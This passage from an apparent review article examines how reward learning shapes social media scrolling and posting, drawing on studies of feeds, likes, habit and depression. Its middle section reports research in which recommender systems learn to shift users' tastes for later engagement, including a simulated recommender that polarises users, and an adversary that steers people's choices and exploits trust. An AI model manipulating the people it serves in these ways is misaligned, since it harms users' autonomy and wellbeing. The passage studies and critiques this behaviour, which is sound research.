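A better-supported explanation is that people persist because unpredictable rewards make it harder to tell when the rewards have ended. If every press has produced a reward, a single miss is strong evidence that something has changed. On a random-ratio schedule that rewards one press in five on average, five misses in a row happen by chance about 33% of the time, so they are weak evidence that the rewards have ended. *Reward-reset interval timing drives patch foraging decisions through neural state transitions* describes a related pattern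 in foraging animals, in which each reward restarts a timer and the animal leaves when the timer runs out. If a person similarly gives up after five dull videos in a row, a higher share of good videos would make visits much longer, because a third of all runs of five are entirely dull when one video in five is good, but only 3% are when half are good.

Personalisation could make a feed more rewarding but also more predictable, and so less like a slot machine. If a recommender raises the share of good videos from 50% to 90%, and a good video is worth 1 and a bad one 0, the average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09. In DW's *How TikTok-style videos keep human brains hooked on content* (2026), the neuroscientist Ben Rein calls personalisation "the engine" and describes infinite scroll and novelty as delivery mechanisms, though Rein also thinks personalisation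 works best combined with unpredictability. The average-reward account supports the emphasis on personalisation, because it predicts that people will use a feed more when its average reward is higher, even if nothing is uncertain.

A feed that adapts continually can also keep producing positive prediction errors without any randomness. If each visit is 0.1 more rewarding than the last and the learning rate is 0.25, a person's expectation trails the reward by about 0.4 for as long as the improvement lasts. Once the feed stops improving, the expectation catches up and the errors fade.

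The psychiatrist Anna Lembke goes further than this modest claim about expectations. She told DW that endless scrolling leads the brain to release less dopamine for similar rewards, so people need more extreme videos to get the same effect. But Marlene Ebster, who led a review of 42 studies of short-form video, told DW there is not yet enough evidence to conclude that the platforms cause "extreme dopamine effects".

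### Old strategies in a new environment

Several of these ideas contribute to a broader argument that people use feeds too much because their ways of learning suit a different environment. A 2025 review, *Old Strategies, New Environments*, presents this argument using three stages: updating an expectation, weighing it against costs such as effort, and choosing an action. Features of social media may interfere at each stage. For example, people tend to learn more readily from information that confirms what they think. Offline, they still meet people who disagree, but a personalised feed may select posts they agree with, so both the bias and the selection favour their existing views.

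Turner and colleagues similarly suggest that a preference for easy rewards may have evolved because it saved energy, but could become a weakness when a like takes almost no effort to give or receive. The refilled feed is perhaps an even clearer case. Leaving when the yield drops is a sensible rule for sources that run out, but the feed doesn't run out, so the rule fails to end the visit.

An unusual environment isn't enough to establish a mismatch, though. Someone who checks their phone more often because the feed has improved is doing what is optimal under the delay formula, so their learning may be working well. To show a mismatch, researchers would have to identify a tendency that helps people under some condition, then show that the feed removes that condition and that people lose out as a result. According to the review, it is unknown whether people's social strategies work as well online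 as offline, and the learning framework offers a way to find out.

The evolutionary part is the hardest to test, since supermarkets, novels and television are also new and a similar story could fit any of them. The part about present conditions is easier to test, because experimenters can restore a stopping point or require some effort and see whether people behave differently.

### Tests on scrolling and on posting

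Researchers have tested the link between average reward and delay mainly on posting, where likes and posting times are recorded. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, adapted the model of Niv and colleagues to the time between posts, and Turner and colleagues also studied posting. In *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, participants scrolled through memes for 14 minutes, but the reward was still likes on the memes they posted. These studies do not show that the same equations describe scrolling, where the reward is the video itself and nobody records how much reward the viewer gets from it.

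The evidence on scrolling is less direct. Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, collected the viewing histories of 347 TikTok users, covering 9.2 million videos. The users' average daily time on the app doubled after 80 days. The share of videos they finished stayed at about 45%, though one might expect it to rise if TikTok was learning their tastes. But after 120 days, their likes for accounts they did not follow had risen by half.

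Zannettou and colleagues suggest that TikTok may favour time spent and likes over whether people finish videos. Foraging theory offers another explanation. If every video improves, viewers can expect more from moving on to the next one, so they become quicker to leave a video they would once have finished. The share of videos they finish could then stay flat while the feed gets better. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and without a comparison group they can't show that better recommendations caused the extra use.

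ConnectSafely's *When TikTok Time Adds Up* summarises a five-month study of 800 US users. Light users went from swiping every 15.1 seconds to every 12.9, and from opening the app four times a day to eight. Heavy users went from swiping every 11.4 seconds to every 10.1. Foraging theory predicts faster swiping as a feed improves, but shorter videos would have the same effect. The delay formula could explain the extra visits, but if effort stayed the same, the average reward would have to quadruple to halve the gap between visits. A growing habit seems at least as likely an explanation.

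Comparisons between users raise a similar problem. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), users with the most personalised feeds liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% for users with the least personalised. Better personalisation may have led to more likes, but more likes also give TikTok more information to personalise with.

Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026), in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, come closer to testing how rewarding the videos are. In two preregistered experiments, they measured how much effort people would make for TikTok, compared with Netflix in one and a devalued version of TikTok in the other, and found no difference in wanting. This counts against the idea that TikTok videos are an unusually powerful reward. But people may use TikTok so much because it takes so little effort, and a task that makes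 them work for it removes that feature. A direct test of the leaving rule would vary the quality of a working feed, keep the effort of swiping the same, and record when people stop.

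## Can a recommender learn to change what its users want?

Watching something can change what a person enjoys next. The examples so far have left this out and treated tastes as fixed, so a feed could only select items that suited them. If a company trains its recommender on engagement over many views, the training may favour items that change people's tastes in ways that raise later engagement, even if nobody at the company intends it.

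### Why the planning horizon matters

Suppose a feed can show one of two items. Item A yields 1 unit of engagement every time. Item B yields 0.8 units the first time and 1.3 each time after that, because the person acquires a taste for it.

| Number of views | Total from A | Total from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.0 |

A system that counts only the next view shows A, and one that counts two or more shows B. If the system counts all future views but discounts later ones by a factor γ, it shows B whenever γ is above 0.4.

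In the language of reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to earn as much total reward as possible, the person's taste is part of the state. The state determines what each choice earns, and the choices alter it in turn:

engagement now = r(taste, item)

next taste = f(taste, item)

A myopic (short-horizon) system maximises only the first line. A long-horizon system also benefits from the second, and it can do so without an explicit model of taste because some sequences of items produce higher totals than others. Neither line measures whether the new taste is good for the person. The totals would be the same whether B was a drama series that takes an episode to get into or a channel of conspiracy theories.

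A recommender with a short horizon has no incentive to change someone's taste, but it may still do so. If it shows B once at random to learn more about the person, B yields 1.3 from then on, and the system keeps showing it.

### Hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks. It can score better by improving its predictions or by making its users more predictable. They call the second route auto-induced distributional shift, because the algorithm changes the data it later receives. The shift can happen because users' interests change or because some kinds of users leave. It is not always bad, since a collision alarm that works well also changes its own data by preventing crashes.

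In this sense, an incentive exists whenever some behaviour would improve the system's score. It is hidden if the training method does not lead the system to act on it. Myopic training should hide the incentive to change users, because the benefit arrives later. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which cooperating loses the learner half a point now but adds one point to the next round. A myopic learner should never cooperate, and learners trained in the ordinary way almost never did.

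The result changed when the researchers trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although each learner's training still counted only the current round. Learners that happened to cooperate tended to score better and so were copied more often. In a separate test without copying, one standard algorithm still cooperated most of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its last action, so it credited the current action with points that the previous one had earned.

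A company could create a similar outer loop by accident. If engineers train every ranker on immediate clicks but keep the versions that retain the most users, they also select for any effect on tastes that improves retention. The selection would probably be much weaker than in the game, because a company compares far fewer versions.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which seeing an article increases a reader's interest in similar ones. Copying the best learners made predictions more accurate and made readers' interests drift faster and further. Moving learners between separate groups of users, so that none could benefit from its earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the simple game but did not work well for the news recommender.

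### Measuring and penalising a shift

A company could instead try to predict how a new recommender would change people's tastes and penalise it for the change. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this on simulated users who drift towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. They scored the items each recommender's users chose by the users' current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. They trained the penalised version on all three scores, weighted equally.

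| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement, but with items that the same users would have valued at about zero at the start. The myopic system also shifted tastes, though less. The penalised system's engagement was about 30% below that of the unpenalised long-horizon system, though Carroll and colleagues describe it as slightly lower. It was only 8% below that of the myopic system. The penalised system's high sum is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers trained the system to raise that sum.

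A company can't observe users' real tastes directly, so it would have to infer them from behaviour. When the researchers did this in the simulation, their estimates still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but overestimated the unpenalised system's sum as 8.91 instead of the true 6.33.

Choosing the comparison is a harder problem. Measuring against initial tastes penalises every change, including changes people are glad of. The random feed is meant to approximate how tastes would develop without a recommender, but a random selection of what people upload also influences them. A platform could at least measure its effects directly. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment on an Indian short-video platform that replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million users with randomly selected posts.

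### What would count as manipulation?

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, propose a test based on why a system makes a recommendation. The test compares the system with one trained the same way in a hypothetical world where recommendations don't affect people's later tastes. If the two systems would make different recommendations in at least one situation, the original exploits what they call user tampering.

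The researchers demonstrated this with five simulated users and three sources of political articles (left, centre and right). Each user saw 30 recommendations. Based on studies of polarisation on social media, the researchers made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side after seeing articles from the opposing side. The "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Showing this user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one therefore reduces expected clicks by 0.3. With 15 recommendations left, this still increases total expected clicks if it raises the chance of a click on each later recommendation by more than 2 percentage points.

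The system learned to shift its users' tastes. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring the user's politics and the second quarter showing mostly articles from the other side. In the second half it showed articles the user agreed with. It could not shift the centrist's tastes, so it recommended centrist articles to that user. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards, so polarising users gained the system little.

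The test identifies a cause but does not show whether the result is harmful. In the example of A and B, a long-horizon system that shows B fails whether B is a good drama or a conspiracy channel. A myopic system that always shows whatever has earned the most so far passes, because it would follow the same rule in both worlds, even if it changes someone's tastes just as much. By contrast, the measure that Carroll and colleagues use measures the size of a shift regardless of its cause.

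Neither approach considers what the person thinks of the change. Krueger and colleagues mention influence that users would not endorse, and they want to allow changes that come from good arguments or evidence. "Manipulation" seems to fit best when the system selected an item for its effect on later tastes and the person would object if they understood this. The second condition is hard to apply because a person's view may differ before and after the change. Someone who now believes a conspiracy theory may be glad to have found the channel, and someone who now loves opera might have refused it beforehand.

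### Steering people in the laboratory

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether software could learn to steer people's choices. For each task, they first trained a neural network to imitate how people play. They then trained a second system, the adversary, to push that network's choices towards a set goal. Finally, the adversary played against new participants recruited online.

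| Task | What the adversary controlled | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares | Which trials each square would pay on | 157 | They chose the target square 70% of the time, against 50% for equal choice |
| Press a key for common shapes but not rare ones | The order of the shapes | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust game, to maximise its own earnings | How much money it returned | 209 | It earned more than a player choosing at random |
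| Trust game, to equalise earnings | How much money it returned | 155 | The gap in earnings was smaller than with a random player |

In the first task, the adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not give the target more rewards than the other square. But participants saw only the result of the square they chose. The adversary rewarded the target early on, then used up the other square's rewards on trials when the participant was unlikely to pick it. A reward that a person never receives produces no prediction error, so it does not raise their expectation of that square.

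In each of the trust game's ten rounds, the participant received 20 units and could invest some of them. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary chose how much to give back. The version that maximised its own earnings returned a lot at first to build trust, then much less, and nothing in the last round.

The adversary needed a good model of the people it was steering. In the task with the squares, an adversary trained on an imitation of human players pushed that imitation towards the target 76% of the time, while one trained against a simple learning algorithm did so only 58% of the time. Platforms have far more data than these researchers did. However, the adversary controlled every reward in the first task, whereas a feed can only choose among existing posts and is only one of many influences on a person.

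The experiments also changed people's choices rather than their tastes, and there is no sign that anyone left with a lasting preference for one of the squares. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, studied the squares task and the key-pressing task and classed 36% of people as resistant to steering. People's behaviour beforehand predicted their susceptibility fairly well, with a correlation of −0.60. The researchers propose auditing platforms by fitting a small neural network to users' behaviour and flagging unusual drift. An auditor would still have to rule out other causes of the drift, such as a new job or an election.

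The fair version of the trust game shows that the same method can serve a benign goal. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, apply a similar idea to feeds, though only in simulation. One module earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. The other earns a point when the user avoids content and loses one for prolonged use. The simulated users mix habit with planning:

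value of an action = β × planned value + (1 − β) × habitual value

Each type of user went through 200 simulations of 100,000 steps. With two engagement-maximising modules, users who found most content addictive usually came to choose the feed's short-term reward too often, while those who found little of it addictive gradually left. Replacing one of these modules with one that discouraged use made use more balanced, but many users eventually left. Balanced use was most stable when both modules learned from every interaction.

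Livella and colleagues conclude that this design reduces addiction-like behaviour without sacrificing engagement, but they describe the results only in words, without effect sizes. They also assumed in their simulation that long sessions are harmful, so it can show that a second module might reduce them, but not that real people would be better off. The simulation also concerns how much people use a feed, whereas the other simulations concern what people like to see on it.

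### Do real feeds change tastes?

The simulations are built on the assumption that a feed can change users' tastes. They show that a recommender can learn to exploit this effect, but they cannot show how large the effect is in real life. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users' tastes, and that not every real setting would be like this.

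Many deployed rankers also optimise for the short term. X's published formula scores each post separately by adding up the predicted reactions to it. Some companies, such as Pinterest, use long-term objectives, which Carroll and colleagues describe as a growing trend. But Pinterest's method does not yet amount to planning a change in someone's interests.

The best recent field evidence comes from an experiment on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative in their views on policy and current events than those who stayed. They also became more likely to follow conservative activists.

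People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no significant change in their political views or in the kinds of accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm, so its influence persists in the chronological feed. Alternatively, people who choose a chronological feed may respond differently in ways the study did not measure. Switching in either direction had no detectable effect on party loyalty, hostility between parties or wellbeing.

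The experiment is good evidence that a real feed can change people's opinions and which accounts they choose to follow, and those choices are closer to tastes than opinions are. It does not show that X's system selected posts to cause these changes. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, which is what ranking by immediate engagement would produce.

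If a person's engagement with B rises from 0.8 to 1.3, the feed may have created a new taste or revealed one they already had, and the engagement record would look the same in both cases. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, favour the second explanation for a lasting rise in use after a sleep-reminder campaign. They suggest that celebrity videos revealed interests the recommender had underestimated. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models how people learn what they like from what a provider offers them. Varied experience lets them find out, while a narrow range of similar items may prevent it. A feed that kept everyone's tastes exactly as they were would therefore have drawbacks too.

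Users can also try to change the recommender. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 people who use platforms with recommenders, and 32 had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people see. In their model, users with mainstream tastes can improve recommendations for a minority by engaging with niche items on purpose. They found similar results using data from the book site Goodreads, although they assumed that 80% of mainstream readers would take part. If the platform's goal is engagement, it gains too, because these users engage more than they otherwise would.

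## Does online feedback shape behaviour as reward learning predicts?

People also learn from the feedback on their own posts. Reward learning predicts that they will post again sooner when their recent posts have received many likes, and that they will post more of the kind of content that received those likes. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly on Instagram and Twitter.

### The pace of posting

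Lindström and colleagues analysed over a million posts by 4,168 people, about half of whom posted on Instagram and the rest on forums for men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. The forums served as a check on the Instagram data, because some people on Instagram post for money or have fake likes.

Their learning model builds on the delay formula. In it, a person compares the likes on each post with their average reward rate and shortens or lengthens the wait before the next one. The model describes each user with three numbers: a learning rate, a starting pace and the burden of posting in quick succession. The rival model uses only one, a constant average pace unaffected by likes. The learning model fit about 70% of Instagram users better, even with a penalty for its extra numbers, and results from the forums were similar.

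The gaps between an Instagram user's posts were about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter when the user's estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, they were 8 to 18% shorter. These responses are weaker than the delay formula predicts. A 1% rise in the reward rate should shorten the gap by about 0.5%, but the measured figure was 0.34% on Instagram and between 0.18% and 0.41% on the forums. Errors in estimating each person's reward rate could explain some of the shortfall.

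A model that assumes a constant posting rate is easy to outperform because it will not fit someone who posts a lot in summer and little in winter, whatever the reason. Likes may also vary with something else that affects posting, such as a holiday that brings both good photos and free time.

To test whether likes themselves affect how often people post, the researchers ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted during a 25-minute session. Each post received a random number of likes, supposedly from other participants. The number ranged from 0 to 9 in one half of the session and from 10 to 19 in the other, and the order varied between people. Gaps between posts were 10.9% longer in the half with fewer likes.

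This is good evidence that likes affect how soon people post. But the effect is modest, even though the average number of likes differed more than threefold. If likes had been the only reward, the delay formula would have predicted gaps at least 80% longer. People presumably had other reasons to post, and they made only about 12 posts each, so they had little time to learn.

Users also differed considerably, and the researchers found four groups when they sorted them by their three numbers. One group's learning rate was so low that likes barely affected its members' pace, and the model without learning described them better. Having many followers also seems to weaken the effect. According to the model, Instagram users with more followers got less value from each additional like, and participants in the experiment who had more Instagram followers responded less to likes.

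### The content of posts

The second prediction is that if angry posts earn more likes than calm ones, people should learn to post more angry ones. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, tested this with 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people and two experiments with 240 participants in total. They preregistered all of this work, setting down their hypotheses and analyses in advance. People who received positive feedback for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again.

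The British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future* explains that, as well as responding to rewards, people may express more outrage when their friends or followers do, a process called norm learning. Likes and shares had a particularly strong effect on people in politically moderate networks. This may be because where outrage is already normal, people need less encouragement to express it and are less surprised when others approve.

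Hiding like counts might weaken the effect of rewards, but people could still learn from how angry everyone else was. Molly Crockett, the study's senior author, calls the amplification of outrage "a clear consequence of social media's business model". Her claim depends not only on learning but also on engagement ranking giving outraged posts more feedback than they would otherwise get.

Negative feedback fits the theory less well. Lindström and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people whose posts received negative evaluations later wrote worse ones, although learning theory predicts they would improve.

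### Adolescents and adults

Adolescents might learn more from likes than adults do, since psychologists have found them especially sensitive to social approval and rejection. Da Silva Pinho and colleagues (2024), in *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback*, applied Lindström and colleagues' model to Instagram posts by 7,718 adolescents and 8,895 adults in their thirties. The adolescents' average learning rate was 44% higher.

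The age groups almost completely overlapped despite this seemingly large difference, because learning rates varied so much within each group. The standardised difference was 0.08. If learning rates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen adolescent would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen adult about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if age made no difference.

The estimates for individuals are also unreliable. The researchers simulated users with known learning rates and tried to recover those rates from the simulated posts. The true and estimated rates correlated at only 0.18. The method could still detect a difference between the averages of two large groups, which was what the study needed, but it could not be used to determine whether a particular teenager was sensitive to likes.

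Likes also explain little of the difference in how often adolescents and adults posted. Adolescents received about 208 likes per post and adults 97, yet adolescents waited 2.2 days between posts and adults 1.3.

The researchers then ran an experiment on mood with 92 people aged 16 to 20 and 102 aged 30 to 40. For seven minutes, participants posted memes that earned 28 to 34 likes each. For the next seven minutes, the available memes earned only 6 to 18. In the theory behind the experiment, mood is a running average of recent prediction errors, so a drop in likes should lower mood until participants come to expect fewer likes.

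On a 100-point scale, mood fell by about 6 points among the adolescents and 3 among the adults, a difference that was only just statistically significant. There was no sign that the change in likes affected the groups' posting speeds differently, although the first study would suggest that adolescents respond more strongly.

The high-like half always came first, so the fall in mood may partly reflect boredom, and adolescents could have tired of the task sooner. A comparison group whose likes stayed constant would have helped to separate boredom from the effect of fewer likes. The experiment also measured mood over only a few minutes, so it provides little evidence on whether likes affect adolescents' mental health over months or years.

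### Learning mixed with habit

People may also keep posting at the same pace out of habit. Turner and colleagues tested this with 2,696 Twitter users who had filled in a happiness questionnaire on a University of Pennsylvania website. They developed their analysis on 1,138 users, preregistered it, and repeated it on the other 1,558. For each person, they used posts from the year around the questionnaire, excluded retweets, and treated posts made within five minutes of each other as one.

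They compared seven models of what determines the gap between posts:

| Model | What determines the expected gap |
|---|---|
| Fixed pace | A constant for each person |
| Changing pace | A gradual drift over time |
| Habit | The person's own recent pace |
| Learning, one rate | Recent likes |
| Learning, two rates | Recent likes, with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises |
| Hybrid, one rate | Recent pace and recent likes |
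| Hybrid, two rates | The same, with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises |

The changing-pace and habit models are harder to outperform than a constant-pace model because they assume people may speed up or slow down for reasons unrelated to likes.

In simplified form, the hybrid works like this:

expected gap = h × habitual gap + (1 − h) × gap based on likes

The habit weight, h, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose someone has recently posted every 2 days, but their likes have risen enough that learning alone would have them post every day. With a habit weight of 0.75, the expected gap is (0.75 × 2) + (0.25 × 1) = 1.75 days. The model treats the actual gap as a random draw around this average. Half of the gaps would be shorter than about 1.2 days, and one in ten would be longer than 4, so even a correct model would predict the time of someone's next post poorly.

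The hybrid models fitted best in both samples, the version with two learning rates in the first and the version with one in the second. They also fitted best when the researchers counted retweets as the reward, and they fitted better than the model from Lindström and colleagues.

The best of the seven models could still describe behaviour poorly, so the researchers added another test. If people learn from likes, a post that does better than expected should be followed by a shorter gap before the next one. The researchers simulated users under each model and measured this relationship with a regression coefficient, which is negative if the prediction holds.

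| Source of the data | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Fixed pace, changing pace or habit | About 0 |
| Learning, one rate | −0.050 |
| Learning, two rates | −0.041 |
| Hybrid, one rate | −0.011 |
| Hybrid, two rates | −0.016 |
| Real users | −0.031 |

Real users sped up after good surprises, which none of the models without learning can reproduce. The users' coefficient lies between those of the hybrid and pure learning models, so the hybrids probably underestimate how much people learn. Turner and colleagues suggest that people may also plan ahead, or learn that the timing of a post affects its likes, neither of which the model includes. This test was not preregistered, so it is exploratory.

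The test rules out a fixed pace, a gradual drift and pure habit, at least in the forms the researchers tried, but not a common cause. For example, someone who tweets about politics may get more likes than usual during an election and have more to say. Simulated users who behaved like this would also show a negative coefficient, even if they ignored their likes.

People who posted more often had higher habit weights, though the relationship was weak (a standardised coefficient of about 0.11, or 0.07 after adjusting for how many posts each person had made). How quickly they posted also depended on a longer stretch of their own past behaviour. In the model with two learning rates, they reacted less to disappointing posts, though their overall learning rate was no lower. Turner and colleagues infer that changing the rewards may affect habitual users less than changing the interface would.

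In this model, "habit" means only a tendency to repeat a recent pace, so an employee who posts company news every morning would look habitual even if they did it on purpose.

Older people had slightly higher habit weights, which fits the finding that adolescents learn more from likes. The association with age was similarly weak. Men also had slightly higher habit weights than women.

The researchers found no link between wellbeing and either learning or habit. They say they can't tell whether there is no link or the study was too small to find one. A strong association with the estimated learning rates is unlikely, since the 95% confidence interval for the standardised coefficient ran from −0.03 to 0.07. But if these estimates are as noisy as those in the Instagram study, they could hide a stronger link with people's true learning rates. The questionnaire measures happiness and optimism,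 which are only moderately related to low mood and anxiety.

### Likes and depression

*The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression* (Mirea, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 17 million posts by 7,736 Twitter users and found that likes affected people with depression more than other users. One might have expected a weaker effect, because people with depression often lose interest in things they used to enjoy and tend to respond less to rewards in laboratory tasks.

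The researchers tested whether people posted more on days after their posts had received more likes than usual, adjusting for how much they had posted the day before. They also tested whether this relationship was stronger in people with depression. The table gives standardised effects, so an effect of 0.03 means that when likes are one standard deviation higher, the next day's posting is 0.03 standard deviations higher.

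| Dataset | Measure of depression | Effect of likes | Difference with depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 1,045 users who tweeted about a diagnosis and 5,001 random users | The tweet | 0.030 | +0.013 |
| 2: 601 users recruited through Twitter ads | One question about the past four weeks | 0.006 (not significant) | +0.026 |
| 3: 1,089 users recruited through a crowdsourcing site | A validated questionnaire | −0.017 | +0.008 |

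The difference has the same sign in all three datasets, despite their different ways of finding people and measuring depression, and the researchers had preregistered the third analysis. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the effects are tiny, and some versions of the analysis were not significant. In the second dataset, the difference disappeared when the researchers used the full range of answers instead of dividing people into high and low groups. In the third, it was not significant when they used a doctor's diagnosis instead of the questionnaire. Retweets showed the pattern only in the third dataset.

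The third dataset also fits poorly with reward learning in general, because people there posted slightly less after days with more likes. The effect was −0.017 at an average level of depression and −0.017 + 0.008 = −0.009 at one standard deviation above it. The effect would reach zero only at a depression score about two standard deviations above average. For most people in this dataset, then, "more reinforced by likes" means that their posting fell less after a day with more likes.

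Mirea and colleagues suggest that the average may be negative because likes tended not to reinforce posting in people who generally received few. All three datasets included people who posted less after good days, so the basic prediction fails for some users even where it holds on average.

Likes might matter more to people with depression because approval from other people motivates them and the small sums of money in laboratory tasks don't. They may also get less social reward offline and use social media to make up for it. Or depending on likes could lead to depression when people get too few. The study measured depression only once and can't distinguish between these explanations. It also covers only people who post, so it leaves out anyone whose depression has led them to stop posting.

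A 2026 preprint by Davidson and colleagues, *Social media reward sensitivity and depressive symptoms over time*, followed people for longer. According to an editorial by Huys and Orben, greater sensitivity to likes predicted a later decline in mental health, but poorer mental health did not predict greater sensitivity. Orben also co-wrote the preprint.

This is some evidence that sensitivity to likes comes before the decline, but it does not show that likes cause it. Loneliness, for example, could make someone care more about likes now and become depressed later. The editorial also gives no effect size, so the link may be too weak to matter for any individual.

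The time lag in the study by Mirea and colleagues can't show whether depressive symptoms came before or after the sensitivity, though Huys and Orben suggest it indicates that the symptoms came first. The lag is between one day's likes and the next day's posts, and the researchers did not know when anyone's symptoms had begun.

### Randomising who gets seen

The best evidence from a working platform is an experiment on Twitter in 2021. In *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026) randomly chose a third of 4.9 million users and multiplied the ranking scores of their tweets by 16 for two weeks. They could not randomise likes without faking them, so they randomised exposure and let other people decide how to respond. They then compared the two groups' behaviour over the following two weeks.

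| Per user | Control group | Difference with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Likes, retweets and replies received during the boost | 269 | +456 |
| Minutes on Twitter afterwards | 589 | +6.0 |
| Tweets written afterwards | 38.3 | +0.7 |
| Likes given to others afterwards | 145 | +2.4 |

Total engagement received nearly tripled on average, but time on the platform rose by only 1%. The extra engagement was also unevenly distributed. The median user received 8 likes, retweets and replies in both groups, so a sixteenfold boost to their scores didn't increase the typical user's feedback, presumably because they posted little or had few followers to see it.

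Because the researchers assigned the boost at random, a busy news week or a run of good tweets can't explain the difference between the groups. Boosting some people's tweets pushes other people's down, but the boosted users made up less than 1% of active Twitter users, so this interference was probably small. The interference would matter if Twitter boosted everyone, since multiplying every score by 16 would leave the ranking unchanged.

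It is less certain that reward learning explains the result. The boost may have brought people new followers, who gave them a larger audience after it ended. The researchers found no systematic evidence that this distorted their estimates but could not rule it out. Replies also count as engagement, and someone may come back to continue a conversation without expecting Twitter to be any more rewarding. However, the extra activity continued after the boost ended, as one would expect if people had learned to value posting more.

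The effect of each like is hard to estimate. Dividing the 6 extra minutes by the 456 extra responses gives less than a second each. That figure is probably so low because very popular accounts received much of the extra engagement, and one more like means little to their owners. A machine-learning method that estimated the effect separately for each type of user gave an average of 8.4 seconds, and over two minutes for the most responsive 1%. At least a quarter of users had negative estimates, which suggests that extra engagement discouraged some people, although some of these estimates may be noise.

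The most responsive users tended to have older accounts and more followers but to use Twitter less regularly. This fits Turner and colleagues' finding that frequent posters are more habitual, but fits less well with Lindström and colleagues' finding that people with many followers respond less to likes. However, the Twitter experiment measured total time on the platform, while Lindström and colleagues measured the gap between posts.

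The experiment is also more relevant to scrolling than the others. Users who received the boost gave more likes to other people, so they must have spent some of their extra time reading. But the reward was still the response to their own posts. Turner and colleagues say that researchers could use their model to study scrolling by treating the contents of the feed as the reward.

Mummalaneni and colleagues propose that platforms use their estimates in ranking:

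score = p × (1 + λθ)

Here p is the chance that a viewer will engage with a post, θ is how many minutes its author would add in response to one more engagement, and λ is the weight the company gives to the author's response. Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of engaging with a typical user's post (θ = 0.12) and a 9% chance of engaging with a highly responsive user's post (θ = 2.36). With λ at 0.1, the first post scores about 0.101 and the second about 0.111, so the responsive user's post ranks first even though the viewer is less likely to engage with it.

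The researchers estimate that one extra engagement for each of the most responsive 1% of users would add about 115,000 minutes of use in total, compared with 30,000 for the most active 1% and 6,000 for the least active. A ranking based on responsiveness would direct likes towards the people whose behaviour they change most. If the results on depression hold up, those people could include a slightly higher share of users with depressive symptoms. Huys and Orben argue that if likes increase engagement in vulnerable groups, platforms should consider safeguards. The Twitter experiment measured activity but not mood or mental health, so it can't show whether the extra attention was good for the people who responded to it.

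## How is a habit told apart from a choice and from an addiction?

Someone who posts every day regardless of the response may be acting from habit, may have a good reason unrelated to likes, or may feel unable to stop. Their posting record can look the same in all three cases, and the hybrid model of Turner and colleagues can't distinguish between them.

The differences appear when something interrupts the behaviour. Suppose Chloe, who always opens her app on the bus, has a flat battery. If she looks out of the window without minding much, her behaviour fits a habit. If she is restless for the whole journey, has repeatedly deleted and reinstalled the app, and keeps losing sleep over it, her behaviour looks more like an addiction. If Ben, who only wanted the address of a party, had a flat battery, he would borrow a phone and ring his friend, which fits a choice.

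### How a habit forms

People start using a site because they find it rewarding. Anderson and Wood (2020), in *Habits and the electronic herd*, describe how repeating the action in the same circumstances links the two in memory. Eventually, noticing a cue, such as a notification, a place, a time of day or a mood like boredom, is enough to bring the action to mind, and people tend to do what they have in mind. The link strengthens gradually, and researchers have found no clear point at which a behaviour becomes a habit.

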